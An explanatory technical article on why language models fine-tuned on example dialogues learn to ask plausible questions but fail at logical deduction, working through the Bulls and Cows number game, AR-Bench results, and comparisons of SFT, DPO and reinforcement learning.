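# Why language models fine-tuned on example dialogues ask plausible questions but fail at logical deduction

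## Background: copying a questioner and deducing from answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on a set of examples so that it gives high probability to the outputs in those examples. It is the usual first step in turning a model trained on general text into an assistant or an agent that uses tools. Each example is a demonstration, which can be a single recorded move or a whole transcript. The teacher is the person or, quite often, the stronger model that produced it. When the task is a conversation, the demonstrations are dialogues, such as a detective questioning suspects, a doctor taking a history, or a player working out a hidden number.

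A model fine-tuned on such dialogues can quickly learn the form of the questions without learning the separate skill of working out what the answers imply. On the benchmark introduced in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved a model's questioning of murder suspects, but the fine-tuned model scored zero at guessing a four-digit number from feedback. Explaining both results requires knowing exactly what SFT rewards and what the deduction consists of. The number game is small enough that we can count out the deduction in full.

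### What the loss measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's parameters, θ, to make the teacher's example responses more probable. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) define the loss, which is the quantity to minimise, as the average negative log-probability of the teacher's response given the prompt.

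A dialogue calls for one more decision, namely whose words to count. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write a transcript as a task followed by alternating turns a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where each a is a turn of the agent and each o is what came back. Standard practice scores the agent's tokens only:

L(θ) = −(1/|A|) · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over every i in A

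Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the transcript, A is the set of positions that hold the agent's tokens, and |A| is the number of those positions. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1. The formula has no other terms, so it doesn't measure whether a question followed from the earlier replies or whether the game ended in a win.

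The model conditions on the other side's replies but is not trained to predict them, because a model trained to predict tool results learns to make them up instead of calling the tool, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns in its chapter on agents. However, *ACC* (2026) points out that the tokens in a reply then affect learning only indirectly, through the agent's later tokens, especially its next action. If a model can predict the teacher's next question fairly well without using the reply, training does little to teach it to use the reply.

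Every scored token also carries the same weight in the loss. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes this point about executed actions and filler text. Suppose the teacher writes "My next guess is 1045." After a handful of examples, the model can predict the words and the full stop with near certainty. Only the digits depend on what the earlier replies ruled out, and they are a small part of the sentence, so much of the early fall in the loss can come from learning the phrasing.

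SFT on an agent's transcripts is therefore a form of behavioural cloning, an older idea from robotics and self-driving cars. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behavioural cloning as reducing imitation to ordinary supervised prediction, where the learner is trained to predict what an expert did in each situation the expert met. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) formalises the problem this way. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same connection and note that neither method uses an explicit reward. The learner also has no influence on which situations it studies, since they all come from the teacher's play, and its errors can compound if it strays from that play.

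The loss does not rule out deduction. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the teacher's choices and the model's. A model that reached the exact minimum would choose as the teacher does in every situation, so if the teacher never made a guess that the replies had excluded, neither would the model. Foster and colleagues prove favourable guarantees for behavioural cloning along these lines, assuming that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's.

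But that statement is about a perfect fit. Zeng and colleagues add that exact minimisation is not achievable for model classes like neural networks, and that they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. A real training run has a finite number of transcripts and ends with an imperfect fit, and some imperfect fits reproduce the phrasing correctly but not the logic.

### Training on pairs and training on outcomes

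Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of outputs instead of single ones. For a given situation x the data hold a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, and the loss for the pair is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model (commonly the one SFT produced), σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred output relative to the rejected one by more than the frozen copy does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented this as a way to learn from preferences without any reinforcement learning. For a guessing game the difference from SFT is real, since a pair can set a possible guess above an impossible one, which no single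 demonstration can do. The outputs are still recorded ones, however, and the model never plays. What it learns also depends on whatever rule sorted the outputs into preferred and rejected. If that rule had nothing to do with logical consistency, neither will the lesson.

Here, reinforcement learning (RL) means training a model to maximise the expected reward, or score, of outputs it generates itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes SFT as a special case of a common family of RL methods. These methods multiply the log-probability of each action by its advantage, which measures how much better than expected the action turned out. In SFT, the actions come from a fixed dataset and every advantage equals 1. Advantages vary in RL, and actions that turn out worse than expected have negative advantages, so training lowers their probability.

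The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward, and limits how far one update can move the model. GRPO has no critic. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model attempts a number puzzle eight times, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins once, the win gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each loss gets about −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. RL can therefore strengthen a deduction that no teacher wrote down, but only if the model sometimes makes that deduction by itself.

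### Active reasoning and its two halves

Most tests of reasoning put everything needed into the question. A standard example is to combine 3, 8, 4 and 6 to make 24. Zhou and colleagues call this passive reasoning. In what they call active reasoning, the solver starts with part of the information and must get the rest by asking or testing, like a travel agent who doesn't know the client's budget or a doctor who hasn't yet examined the patient.

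Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, give the idea a formal shape. There is a hidden state s* (the diagnosis, the user's preference, the secret number) which the agent cannot observe. At each turn t the agent holds a belief bₜ, a probability distribution over what s* might be. It then does two things:

- In action selection it picks a question, guess or tool call aₜ on the strength of bₜ, which determines what it can learn next.
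- In belief tracking it takes in the reply oₜ and moves from bₜ to a new belief bₜ₊₁.

Zou and colleagues use the belief as an analytical device to describe whatever understanding of the task the model has from its parameters and the conversation so far. The model need not store an actual distribution.

The distinction between asking and deducing matters because a final score combines the two. Zou and colleagues showed this in two tasks. In one, the agent compares pairs of items to infer a user's hidden tastes; in the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient. They kept the agent's sequence of questions and replaced only its belief updates, using hand-written rules or a stronger model. The correlation between how informative the questions were and how well the episode ended became much higher. With the agent's own weak updates, a good question brought hardly any reward because the agent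 didn't use the answer, so someone looking at the outcome alone might have blamed the questions.

The usual unit for scoring individual questions is the bit. If N answers are still possible and equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, and the information gained in one exchange is the reduction in that uncertainty. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) applies this measure to a game in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to find one of 40 cities. The starting uncertainty is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, and a separate model removes the excluded cities after each answer. When Qwen3-8B played without written reasoning, its questions gained an average of 4.95 bits per game, typically leaving one or two cities on the separate model's list. Yet Qwen3-8B identified the target in only 8% of games. When it could see the list of remaining cities at every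 turn, it won 77%. For a larger Qwen model, also without written reasoning, seeing the list raised the win rate from 10% to 100%.

Those jumps probably reflect, in large part, a failure of belief tracking. But the comparison does not isolate belief tracking, because the list also gives the player the forty cities in the game, which it would otherwise have to guess. The number game avoids this problem because its rules fix the set of possible answers from the start.

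### The number game, worked through

In Bulls and Cows, also called Hit & Blow or MOO, one side picks a secret of four different digits, which may start with zero, and the other side guesses numbers of the same kind. The reply to each guess gives the number of digits that are right and in place, and the number that are in the secret but misplaced. Zhou and colleagues include the game in their benchmark, where a simple function computes the replies. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible secrets, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty.

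The candidate set is the set of all secrets consistent with the replies so far. At the start it holds all 5,040. We can assume the first guess is 0123 without loss of generality, because before any reply all guesses are equivalent up to a renaming of the digits. The fourteen possible replies divide the 5,040 secrets into groups of very unequal size. *An optimal MOO strategy* (Tanaka, 2022), the English translation of a 1996 paper, lists the size of each group and the second guess that leads to the fewest guesses overall.

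| In place | Misplaced | Secrets left | Best second guess in Tanaka's strategy | Can that guess be the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,440 | 1456 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1,260 | 1245 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 720 | 0245 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 480 | 0456 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 360 | 4567 | yes |
| 0 | 3 | 264 | 1435 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 216 | 0245 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 0245 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 72 | 0145 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 24 | 0245 | no |
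| 0 | 4 | 9 | 1230 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0134 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0132 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | (solved) | |

For "none in place, one misplaced", the secret contains one of the four guessed digits (4 choices) in one of the three places where the guess did not have it (3 choices), and the other three places hold different digits chosen from the six not in the guess (6 × 5 × 4 = 120), so there are 4 × 3 × 120 = 1,440 possible secrets. For "none in place, two misplaced", there are 6 pairs of guessed digits, 7 ways to place each pair so that neither digit keeps its old position, and 6 × 5 = 30 ways to fill the other two places, which gives 6 × 7 × 30 = 1,260.

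How much does the opening guess tell the player? A reply that leaves n secrets has probability n/5,040 and leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is the starting uncertainty minus the average of what remains:

log₂ 5,040 − Σ (n/5,040) · log₂ n = 12.30 − 9.53 = 2.77 bits

With fourteen possible replies, a guess can gain at most log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits, and only if all fourteen are equally likely. The same table gives the expected number of candidates left. A group of n candidates remains with probability n/5,040, so the expected number is Σ n²/5,040, or about 931. On average, a single reply removes more than four fifths of the possibilities.

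If the reply to the opening guess 0123 is "none in place, two misplaced", 1,260 candidates remain. Two reasonable second guesses are 1045 and 0145, which both keep 0 and 1 from the opening and add the new digits 4 and 5. We can test whether a guess could be the secret by assuming it is and working out what the opening would have scored. If the secret were 1045, the 0 and 1 in the opening would both have been misplaced, which matches the reply. So 1045 is still a candidate, and a guess that is still a candidate is called a consistent guess. If the secret were 0145, the 0 and 1 would both have been in place, which contradicts the reply, so 0145 cannot be the secret.

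The guess 0145 is also a worse question than 1045. Over the 1,260 candidates, 0145 has an expected gain of 2.39 bits and leaves about 313 candidates on average, while 1045 has an expected gain of 2.93 bits and leaves about 207. This is partly because 0145 tests something the player already knows, that 0 and 1 are not in those places.

Still, 0145 gains 2.39 bits, which is most of what the better guess gains. Sometimes a guess that cannot be the secret is even the best one available. In six of the thirteen cases where the game goes on, the second guess in Tanaka's strategy is inconsistent with the first reply. After "two in place, one misplaced", that guess is 0145 itself. The strategy uses 0245 after four different replies, though it could be the secret after only one of them. So an inconsistent guess alone does not prove that a player has lost track. An expert may make the same guess as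 a confused player, giving up the chance of an immediate win to split the candidates more evenly. Telling the two apart requires working out the candidate set from the history.

Tanaka searched the game exhaustively and found a strategy that solves all 5,040 secrets once each in a total of 26,274 guesses, an average of 5.213. Tanaka's web page *The Minimum Strategy and the Strongest Strategy of the Number Guessing Game* states that no strategy has a lower average. The strategy never needs more than seven guesses, and it needs seven for only 74 secrets. The best strategy is harder to find for most games of this family. *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games* (2023) reports that the exact minimum is infeasible to calculate for most candidate sets in a game like Wordle, so its method searches only the most promising guesses at each turn.

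A player can do well at the number game without the exhaustive search. Tanaka describes an earlier program by J. Larmouth that looked only one move ahead. It chose the guess expected to leave the least uncertainty, with a small bonus for guesses that could be the secret. It averaged 5.24 guesses per game, about 0.03 more than the exhaustive search. Playing well therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the candidate set correct and counting how a guess would divide it.

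### What stands in the transcript and what does not

Tanaka prints a sample game in which the secret is 3951. A transcript of the game would contain only the first two columns below. The last column shows the size of the candidate set after each reply, calculated by applying the rules.

| Guess | Reply | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 0123 | 0 in place, 2 misplaced | 1,260 |
| 1245 | 0 in place, 2 misplaced | 284 |
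| 2671 | 1 in place, 0 misplaced | 60 |
| 2850 | 1 in place, 0 misplaced | 6 |
| 9351 | 2 in place, 2 misplaced | 1 |
| 3951 | 4 in place | solved |

Every guess here is consistent with all the replies before it. By the fifth turn, only 2394, 2439, 2934, 3951, 4831 and 9351 are still possible, and the fifth reply leaves only one of them.

The last move swaps the first two digits of the previous guess, and the player needs the earlier replies to work out that swap. When a guess has two digits in place and two misplaced, any of six pairs could be the one to swap, so always swapping the first two is useless as a rule. Once the player knows that the digits are 9, 3, 5 and 1, the guess 2671 shares only the 1 with the secret, and its reply was "one in place", so the 1 comes last. The guess 2850 shares only the 5, also in place, so the 5 comes third. That leaves 9 and 3 to change places. A model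 trained on this transcript lowers its loss by giving high probability to the digits 3951, and on this one example a habit of swapping the first two digits does that as well as deduction. Other transcripts would contradict the habit, and training on enough of them should weaken it. But there are many possible histories. Two free guesses alone make more than 25 million ordered pairs, before counting replies, though many of those pairs are the same up to a renaming of digits.

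SFT also doesn't distinguish a reasonable alternative from a logical error. Suppose the demonstrated second guess is 1045. After the same reply, 2045 is also possible, while 0145 is impossible. The loss on that example treats both the same way, because any probability assigned to either number reduces the probability left for 1045.

SFT does not score the replies, although they are the part of the record most directly tied to the candidate set. A player predicting the reply to a guess should give each possible reply a probability equal to the share of remaining candidates that would produce it. For the opening guess, the probability of "none in place, one misplaced" is 1,440 in 5,040. Predicting replies well therefore requires the same elimination of candidates as guessing well. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of scoring replies during training, using computer terminals rather than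 puzzles. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 50,000 terminal sessions, once with standard SFT and once with the terminal's output also counted in the loss. After standard SFT, the models predicted terminal output worse than they had before any fine-tuning.

At first this made little difference. On a set of unseen terminal tasks, the smaller model solved 4.5% at the first try after standard SFT and 4.4% with the outputs included. A gap appeared only after identical RL, when the two versions solved 5.6% and 7.2% respectively. The larger model's results were mixed. The version trained on outputs did worse with a single try (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). Copying actions can evidently weaken a model's grasp of their consequences without immediately lowering its score. Whether scoring the replies would help a number guesser is an open question, but the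 terminal results give no reason to expect much benefit before RL.

A more direct remedy is for the teacher to write down the elimination as a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate steps that a model or person writes before a question, guess or answer. For the last move of the sample game, the trace would need only two facts, that the 1 must be last and that the 5 must be third. Output-only data contain the question or guess without these steps, as in the six guesses and six replies above. A reader who knows the rules can work out both facts from those guesses and replies, but neither fact appears in the tokens that SFT trains the model to reproduce.

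## The active reasoning benchmark: better detective scores, zero at number guessing

Zhou and colleagues trained models on this kind of output-only data for all three games in AR-Bench, the benchmark they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The demonstrations also had other flaws, which probably explain part of the score of zero at number guessing.

### Three games of 25 rounds

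In a detective case, the model reads a short description of a murder and five suspects. It asks one suspect a question in each round and names the murderer after 25 rounds, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the time. The murderer has a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. One innocent suspect is a decoy who has no connection to the crime but is instructed to attract suspicion, and the other innocent suspects each lack one of the three. In a situation puzzle, the model is given a strange fact, such as a family receiving a letter from a man buried months earlier. It asks yes-or-no questions and then writes an explanation. In Bulls and Cows, a number-guessing game, the model makes 25 guesses before giving its final answer.

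GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote the cases and puzzles, and Zhou and colleagues checked them by hand. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, plays the suspects and answers the yes-or-no questions. On 200 puzzle questions, its answers matched the researchers' own 96% of the time. The detective cases and the situation puzzles each have 400 examples for training and 100 for testing. The number game uses all 5,040 possible secret numbers, with 4,940 for training and 100 for testing.

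Detective cases are scored by the share of murderers correctly named, and number guessing by exact match. Situation puzzles are scored by character-level F1, which measures how much the text characters in the model's explanation overlap with those in the reference. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, point out that the right characters in random order would get a perfect score, and they used a different measure when they ran the same puzzles. Differences of a few points on this game therefore mean little.

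Each game also has a process score. Every detective case and situation puzzle comes with a list of key questions, and Llama-3.1-405B judges how many of them the dialogue so far can answer. For numbers, the process score of a guess is

(digits in place + ½ · digits misplaced) / 4

A guess made without using the replies scores 25% on average, because each digit has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the right place and a 3 in 10 chance of being correct but misplaced. A wrong guess can score as much as 75%.

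### A small model as the teacher

The teacher was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, used with a simple tree search. In each round the model proposed three moves and a selection rule picked one. In detective cases, Llama-3.1-405B chose the most promising question. In situation puzzles, the rule ranked questions answered "yes" first, then "no", then "unknown". In the number game, it picked the guess with the most correct digits.

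The rules for puzzles and numbers have little to do with good reasoning. A question that is certain to get a "yes" provides no information. The number of correct digits in a guess depends on the secret, which the player can't see, so the rule for numbers can rank a lucky guess above a logical one. Suppose the secret is 3951 and the opening guess, 0123, got "none in place, two misplaced". 1245 is consistent with that reply, but 3150 is not, because it has a 1 in the same place as 0123. The rule still picks 3150, because it has three of the secret's digits and 1245 has only two. A model trained on that choice learns to make a guess that the reply had already ruled out.

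Zhou and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of how they finally sorted the data. In the main text, they label a move positive if the process score rose after it and negative otherwise. In the appendix, they label moves according to the search's preferences. This makes little difference for number guessing, since both methods count correct digits. SFT used only the positive examples, which came to 8,348 detective questions, 10,046 puzzle questions and 15,028 guesses, or about three guesses for each secret number in the training set. DPO used the negative examples too.

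The training targets contained only questions and guesses. The researchers trained for three passes over the data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A larger student, Llama-3.1-70B, also learned from the weaker model's moves. For this student they used QLoRA, which works like LoRA but compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits.

The training data included the number game, with the same rules and format as the test but different secrets. Because the training covered both murder cases and the number game, the fact that SFT helped with the first and not the second doesn't show whether skill transfers from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues don't state whether they trained one model on all three games or a separate model for each. If they trained separate models, the model that improved on murder cases is not the one that failed at guessing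 numbers. If they trained a single model, guesses made up 45% of its examples, and the three games may have interfered with each other.

### The scores

The table gives the outcome score out of 100, with the process score after 25 rounds in brackets as a percentage. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained only the instructions, and "few-shot" means it also contained examples.

| Player | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Numbers |
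|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, zero-shot | 31 (43.0) | 43 (28.6) | 0 (28.6) |
| Llama 8B, few-shot | 32 (43.5) | 55 (29.4) | 0 (29.1) |
| Llama 8B with tree search (the teacher) | 45 (43.8) | 53 (24.0) | 2 (45.5) |
| Llama 8B after SFT | 62 (34.8) | 39 (14.5) | 0 (42.6) |
| Llama 8B after DPO | 39 (37.3) | 40 (15.6) | 1 (48.0) |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 40 (43.0) | 54 (32.2) | 8 (44.8) |
| Llama 70B, few-shot | 61 (47.3) | 67 (40.0) | 9 (50.6) |
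| Llama 70B after SFT | 59 (48.2) | 50 (16.6) | 0 (38.5) |
| Llama 70B after DPO | 53 (51.4) | 47 (31.3) | 6 (51.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 62 (44.0) | 41 (40.8) | 6 (43.6) |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 54 (51.2) | 63 (44.0) | 35 (70.1) |
| Undergraduates | 80 | 67 | 100 |

The human test was small, and Zhou and colleagues call it "demo-level", but the students solved every number puzzle.

SFT doubled the 8B model's detective score, putting it above GPT-4o. On situation puzzles, outcome scores fell by four points for both models, which is too small a change to interpret with that metric. Process scores fell by about half, which may well be because a model trained on questions that got a "yes" learns to ask things it could already have assumed.

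### What raised the detective score

The 8B model named the murderer twice as often after fine-tuning, but its process score doesn't suggest that it asked better questions. After five rounds, its dialogues had answered slightly more of the key questions than before training (24.3% against 20.7%). Progress then slowed, and by round 25 they had answered fewer than before training (34.8% against 43.0%).

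Part of the gain may come from an unusually low starting point. Zhou and colleagues also ran the untrained 8B model with other sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. Its detective score ranged from 31 to 45, and the main results use the setting that gave 31. Measured from 45, the trained model's score of 62 is a gain of 17 points instead of 31. Some improvement is probably real, because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 45 and 62 only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

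The 70B model's gain is even less certain. Its score before training is 40 in the main results but 55 in a later comparison that cites the same result. Few-shot prompting without training reached 61, two points more than SFT.

The process score is also a poor guide to detective accuracy in models without fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini had a lower process score than GPT-4o but named more murderers. With 100 rounds, the 70B model's process score rose to 56.7%, but it named only 37 murderers. The key questions cover the whole case, while identifying the murderer among five suspects may take only one or two decisive facts about that person. A narrow interrogation could therefore score worse on the key questions and still lead to the right suspect.

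Another possibility is that the 8B model got better at using the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this skill separately by giving several untrained models the same interrogations and asking each to name the murderer. The untrained 8B model identified 41 murderers from the 70B model's interrogations and 31 from its own, although both sets had a process score of 43.0%. GPT-4o-mini identified 53 from the 70B model's interrogations. In the error analysis, the 8B model had overlooked critical evidence in 61% of the detective cases it got wrong, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, so it had plenty of room to improve at using the answers.

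GPT-4o had more trouble asking about the right things. In one failed case, the decoy mentioned overhearing something about "the manuscript", and GPT-4o's next nine questions were all about manuscripts. The librarian had seen the murderer leave the building upset, but GPT-4o never asked her about the murderer.

The shared-transcript experiment did not include the fine-tuned models. Giving a fine-tuned model's interrogations to a model that wasn't fine-tuned, and vice versa, would show whether fine-tuning had improved the questions or the deductions. This would separate action selection from belief tracking, as Zou and colleagues propose.

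Echarghaoui and colleagues made a similar comparison in medicine. They fine-tuned the same 8B Llama model to question simulated patients, then had two models use each dialogue to answer a multiple-choice clinical question. The accuracy of a separate model, which stayed the same throughout, rose from 67.5% to 72.9%, so the questions had improved. The questioner's own accuracy rose from 52.9% to 63.5%. Its larger gain suggests that it had also become better at interpreting the dialogues, though a weaker model may benefit more from a clearer dialogue.

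Another possible explanation is that SFT changed which suspect the model tends to name. In both detective cases that Zhou and colleagues print in full, the murderer is the first suspect listed. Two cases are far too few to show whether this is common in the test set, but if it is, a model that favours the first name would score well without deducing anything. A count of the model's answers by position would test this, but the results don't include one.

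Whatever the cause, SFT on the detective task trained the model to produce questions, and the training data contained no final verdicts. The model gave its verdict in response to a separate prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasons before the answer. In the number game, by contrast, every guess is both a question and the result of a deduction, and the prompt ends with "Next guess:", which cues the model to give a number straight away.

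### Closer guesses, no wins

In number guessing, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's process score from 28.6% to 42.6%, but its exact-match score stayed at zero. Blind guesses would average about 25%, and over a hundred puzzles that average would rarely be off by more than three points. The model's guesses were therefore barely better than blind ones before fine-tuning but clearly better afterward, so the fine-tuned model must have been making some use of the replies, perhaps by keeping digits that had scored well.

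The selection rule had favoured guesses with many correct digits, so this is roughly what the demonstrations taught. But getting closer to the secret on average is different from working out what it is. One of GPT-4o's lost games shows how far apart they can be. These are its first five guesses, with the number of candidates left after each reply, calculated from the rules:

| Guess | Reply | Candidates left |
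|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1 in place, 0 misplaced | 480 |
| 1567 | 1 in place, 1 misplaced | 90 |
| 1589 | 1 in place, 2 misplaced | 10 |
| 1890 | 1 in place, 2 misplaced | 3 |
| 1985 | 1 in place, 2 misplaced | 1 |

Only 1058 was still possible, but GPT-4o made twenty more guesses without trying it. It guessed 1958 eight times, each time getting feedback that three digits were in place. It then gave 1958 as its final answer, which has a process score of 75%.

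Zhou and colleagues sorted errors like these into two overlapping types. In the number games it lost, the untrained 8B model misunderstood the feedback 78% of the time, and 81% of the time it found a correct digit but failed to work out its position. For GPT-4o the figures were 61% and 55%. The researchers did not publish the same analysis for the fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear whether SFT changed the type of error or only brought wrong guesses closer to the answer.

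In number guessing, using a stronger model to work out the secret from the game transcript barely helped. Each of the five models found 7 or 8 of the hundred secrets from the 70B model's games, and between 10 and 13 from the 405B model's games. Some transcripts may not have contained enough information to identify the secret, particularly if the player kept repeating guesses. Calculating which numbers were still possible at the end of each game would show how many transcripts contained enough information.

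After SFT, the 70B model's process score fell from 44.8% to 38.5%, and its exact match fell from 8 to 0. The lost wins may explain most of the drop in process score. If a solved game counts as 100% at round 25, the eight wins contributed 8 points to the original average, and the other 92 games averaged 40.0%. That is only slightly above the 38.5% average after SFT, when the model lost all 100 games, so its losing guesses would be about as close as before.

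The fall from 8 to 0 is unlikely to be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.007. A paired test is more appropriate because both versions were tested on the same hundred secrets. Eight games changed result, all in the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.008, if both directions were equally likely. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs.

The 8B model's zero is much weaker evidence that SFT does damage, because that model won no games before SFT either. Even a model with a true win rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of losing a hundred games in a row. For the small model, the results show that SFT failed to teach the game, but not that it made the model worse.

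### Memorised patterns, missing reasoning or a weak teacher

Zhou and colleagues attribute the zeros partly to SFT, which they write "tends to memorize training data", so the models learned number patterns instead of deduction. They add that the data contained only questions and guesses, without the reasoning traces that a symbolic task needs. They think the models did better on detective cases because free-form questions are better material for learning active reasoning.

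To test the first claim, we would need the models' accuracy on the training secrets. A model that had memorised its data should do well on those and badly on the test secrets, but Zhou and colleagues report only the test results. The 8B model's process score counts against pure memorisation, since its guesses got closer to secrets it had never seen in training. The model may still have memorised particular responses to common openings, but it had also learned something that carried over to new games.

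The sample game with the secret 3951 showed little of the elimination, so missing reasoning is a plausible cause. But AR-Bench has no second training set that includes the reasoning, so its results cannot show how much the omission mattered.

A simpler explanation is that the teacher couldn't play the game. Even with the tree search, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 2 of the 100 test puzzles. It made 75 proposals per game, and 75 different numbers chosen at random would include the secret 1.5% of the time. If it won at the same rate on the training secrets, playing each once, only about a hundred of the 15,028 demonstrated guesses were correct. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would also win 2% of its games, so it would have a 13% chance of winning none out of a hundred.

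Results from another guessing game also suggest that the teacher was weak. *MastermindEval* (2025) tested models on Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden code from similar feedback. It counts a game as perfect if the player guesses the code as soon as earlier guesses have ruled out every other one. Across four sizes of game, Llama-3.1-8B played perfectly 4% to 10% of the time, although it was prompted to analyse the feedback step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so 78% to 96% of the time. Language models could therefore already do this kind of deduction in early 2025, but AR-Bench took its demonstrations from a model that rarely succeeded at it.

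The process scores also look like the result of copying. The 8B student rose from 28.6% to 42.6% and the 70B student fell from 44.8% to 38.5%, so they ended much closer together. Both finished below the teacher's 45.5%. They could hardly have matched it by imitation, because the teacher's search compared three guesses with the secret before choosing one, and the students had to choose without that comparison.

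Training on the 8B model's moves could hurt the 70B model most, because it meant learning from worse play than its own. The 70B model already solved 8 puzzles by itself and 14 with its own tree search.

However, the weak teacher is only part of the explanation. DPO used proposals from the same search, yet the 70B model solved 6 puzzles after DPO and none after SFT. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. DPO also ran on 4-bit weights, so compression is unlikely to have caused the zero. The results probably differ because DPO only trains the model to prefer the better of two proposals, while SFT trains it to copy the teacher's moves, including bad ones that passed the selection rule.

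The 8B student beat its teacher by 62 to 45 on the detective task, but this is consistent with the weak-teacher explanation. The student copied only the teacher's questions, which Llama-3.1-405B had chosen, and reached its own verdicts.

A short program like Larmouth's, which looks only one move ahead, would have been a good teacher for the number game and easy to build. Training a model on the program's guesses alone would test the weak-teacher explanation, because every move would be sound but the demonstrations would still lack written reasoning. If the student still won no games, the teacher's mistakes could not be the cause.

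Zhou and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is a small, carefully made dataset that includes the reasoning behind each question, possibly written by people because current models often ask poor questions. The other is RL that rewards only a correct final answer. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) applies RL to a variant of the number game and also prompts the model to write out its reasoning before every guess.

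Echarghaoui and colleagues' medical experiment did use a stronger teacher, BALAR. It keeps a probability for each combination of the patient's possible characteristics and updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer. A language model supplies rough judgements of what is likely, but ordinary code does the calculation. BALAR then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Unlike the selection rule for numbers, this choice depends only on what the questioner has learned so far.

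Before training, the 8B student typically asked only two or three different questions in 25 turns. After SFT it asked about five. The separate reader reached 72.9% accuracy using the student's dialogues, close to the 73.6% that BALAR reached with a 32-billion-parameter model, though on a somewhat different test. Training the fine-tuned model further raised the reader's accuracy to 74.8% with DPO and 75.6% with RL.

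So SFT on a questioner's moves can work when the moves are good. But this experiment changed the content of the demonstrations as well as the teacher. Each target contained a short summary of BALAR's current beliefs about the patient before the question, so the student practised tracking beliefs as well as asking. The task was also more forgiving than the number game, because a reader can choose the right one of a few clinical answers from an incomplete history, while a four-digit guess with one wrong digit is a loss.

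## Dialogue games: trained on some, tested on others

AR-Bench tested models on new examples of the games they had trained on. If copying dialogues teaches a general skill of asking and deducing, a model should also improve at games it has never practised. Several studies have tested for this transfer and got conflicting results, partly because most of their scores combine whether the model solved the problem with whether it followed the rules.

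### Copying a Twenty Questions player

An early experiment used one game and varied what the player had to guess. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2024) introduced the Entity-Deduction Arena, a form of Twenty Questions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is given the target and answers "yes", "no" or something like "can't say". The targets are 500 everyday things and 500 celebrities, with 300 of each for training.

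The student models were two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. GPT-3.5 was also the teacher. It played games with all 600 training targets, and the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna either on all of those games or only on the ones GPT-3.5 won. They then used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to further train the models fine-tuned on winning games. This stage used only things as targets, so the models had seen celebrities during fine-tuning but not during reinforcement learning. None of the test targets appeared in either stage.

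The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over five runs on 30 targets of each kind.

| Player | Things | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the teacher) | 28 | 27 |
| Vicuna 7B, untrained | 9 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B, cloned from all games | 13 | 16 |
| Vicuna 7B, cloned from won games | 23 | 15 |
| Vicuna 7B, cloned from won games, then RL | 26 | 16 |
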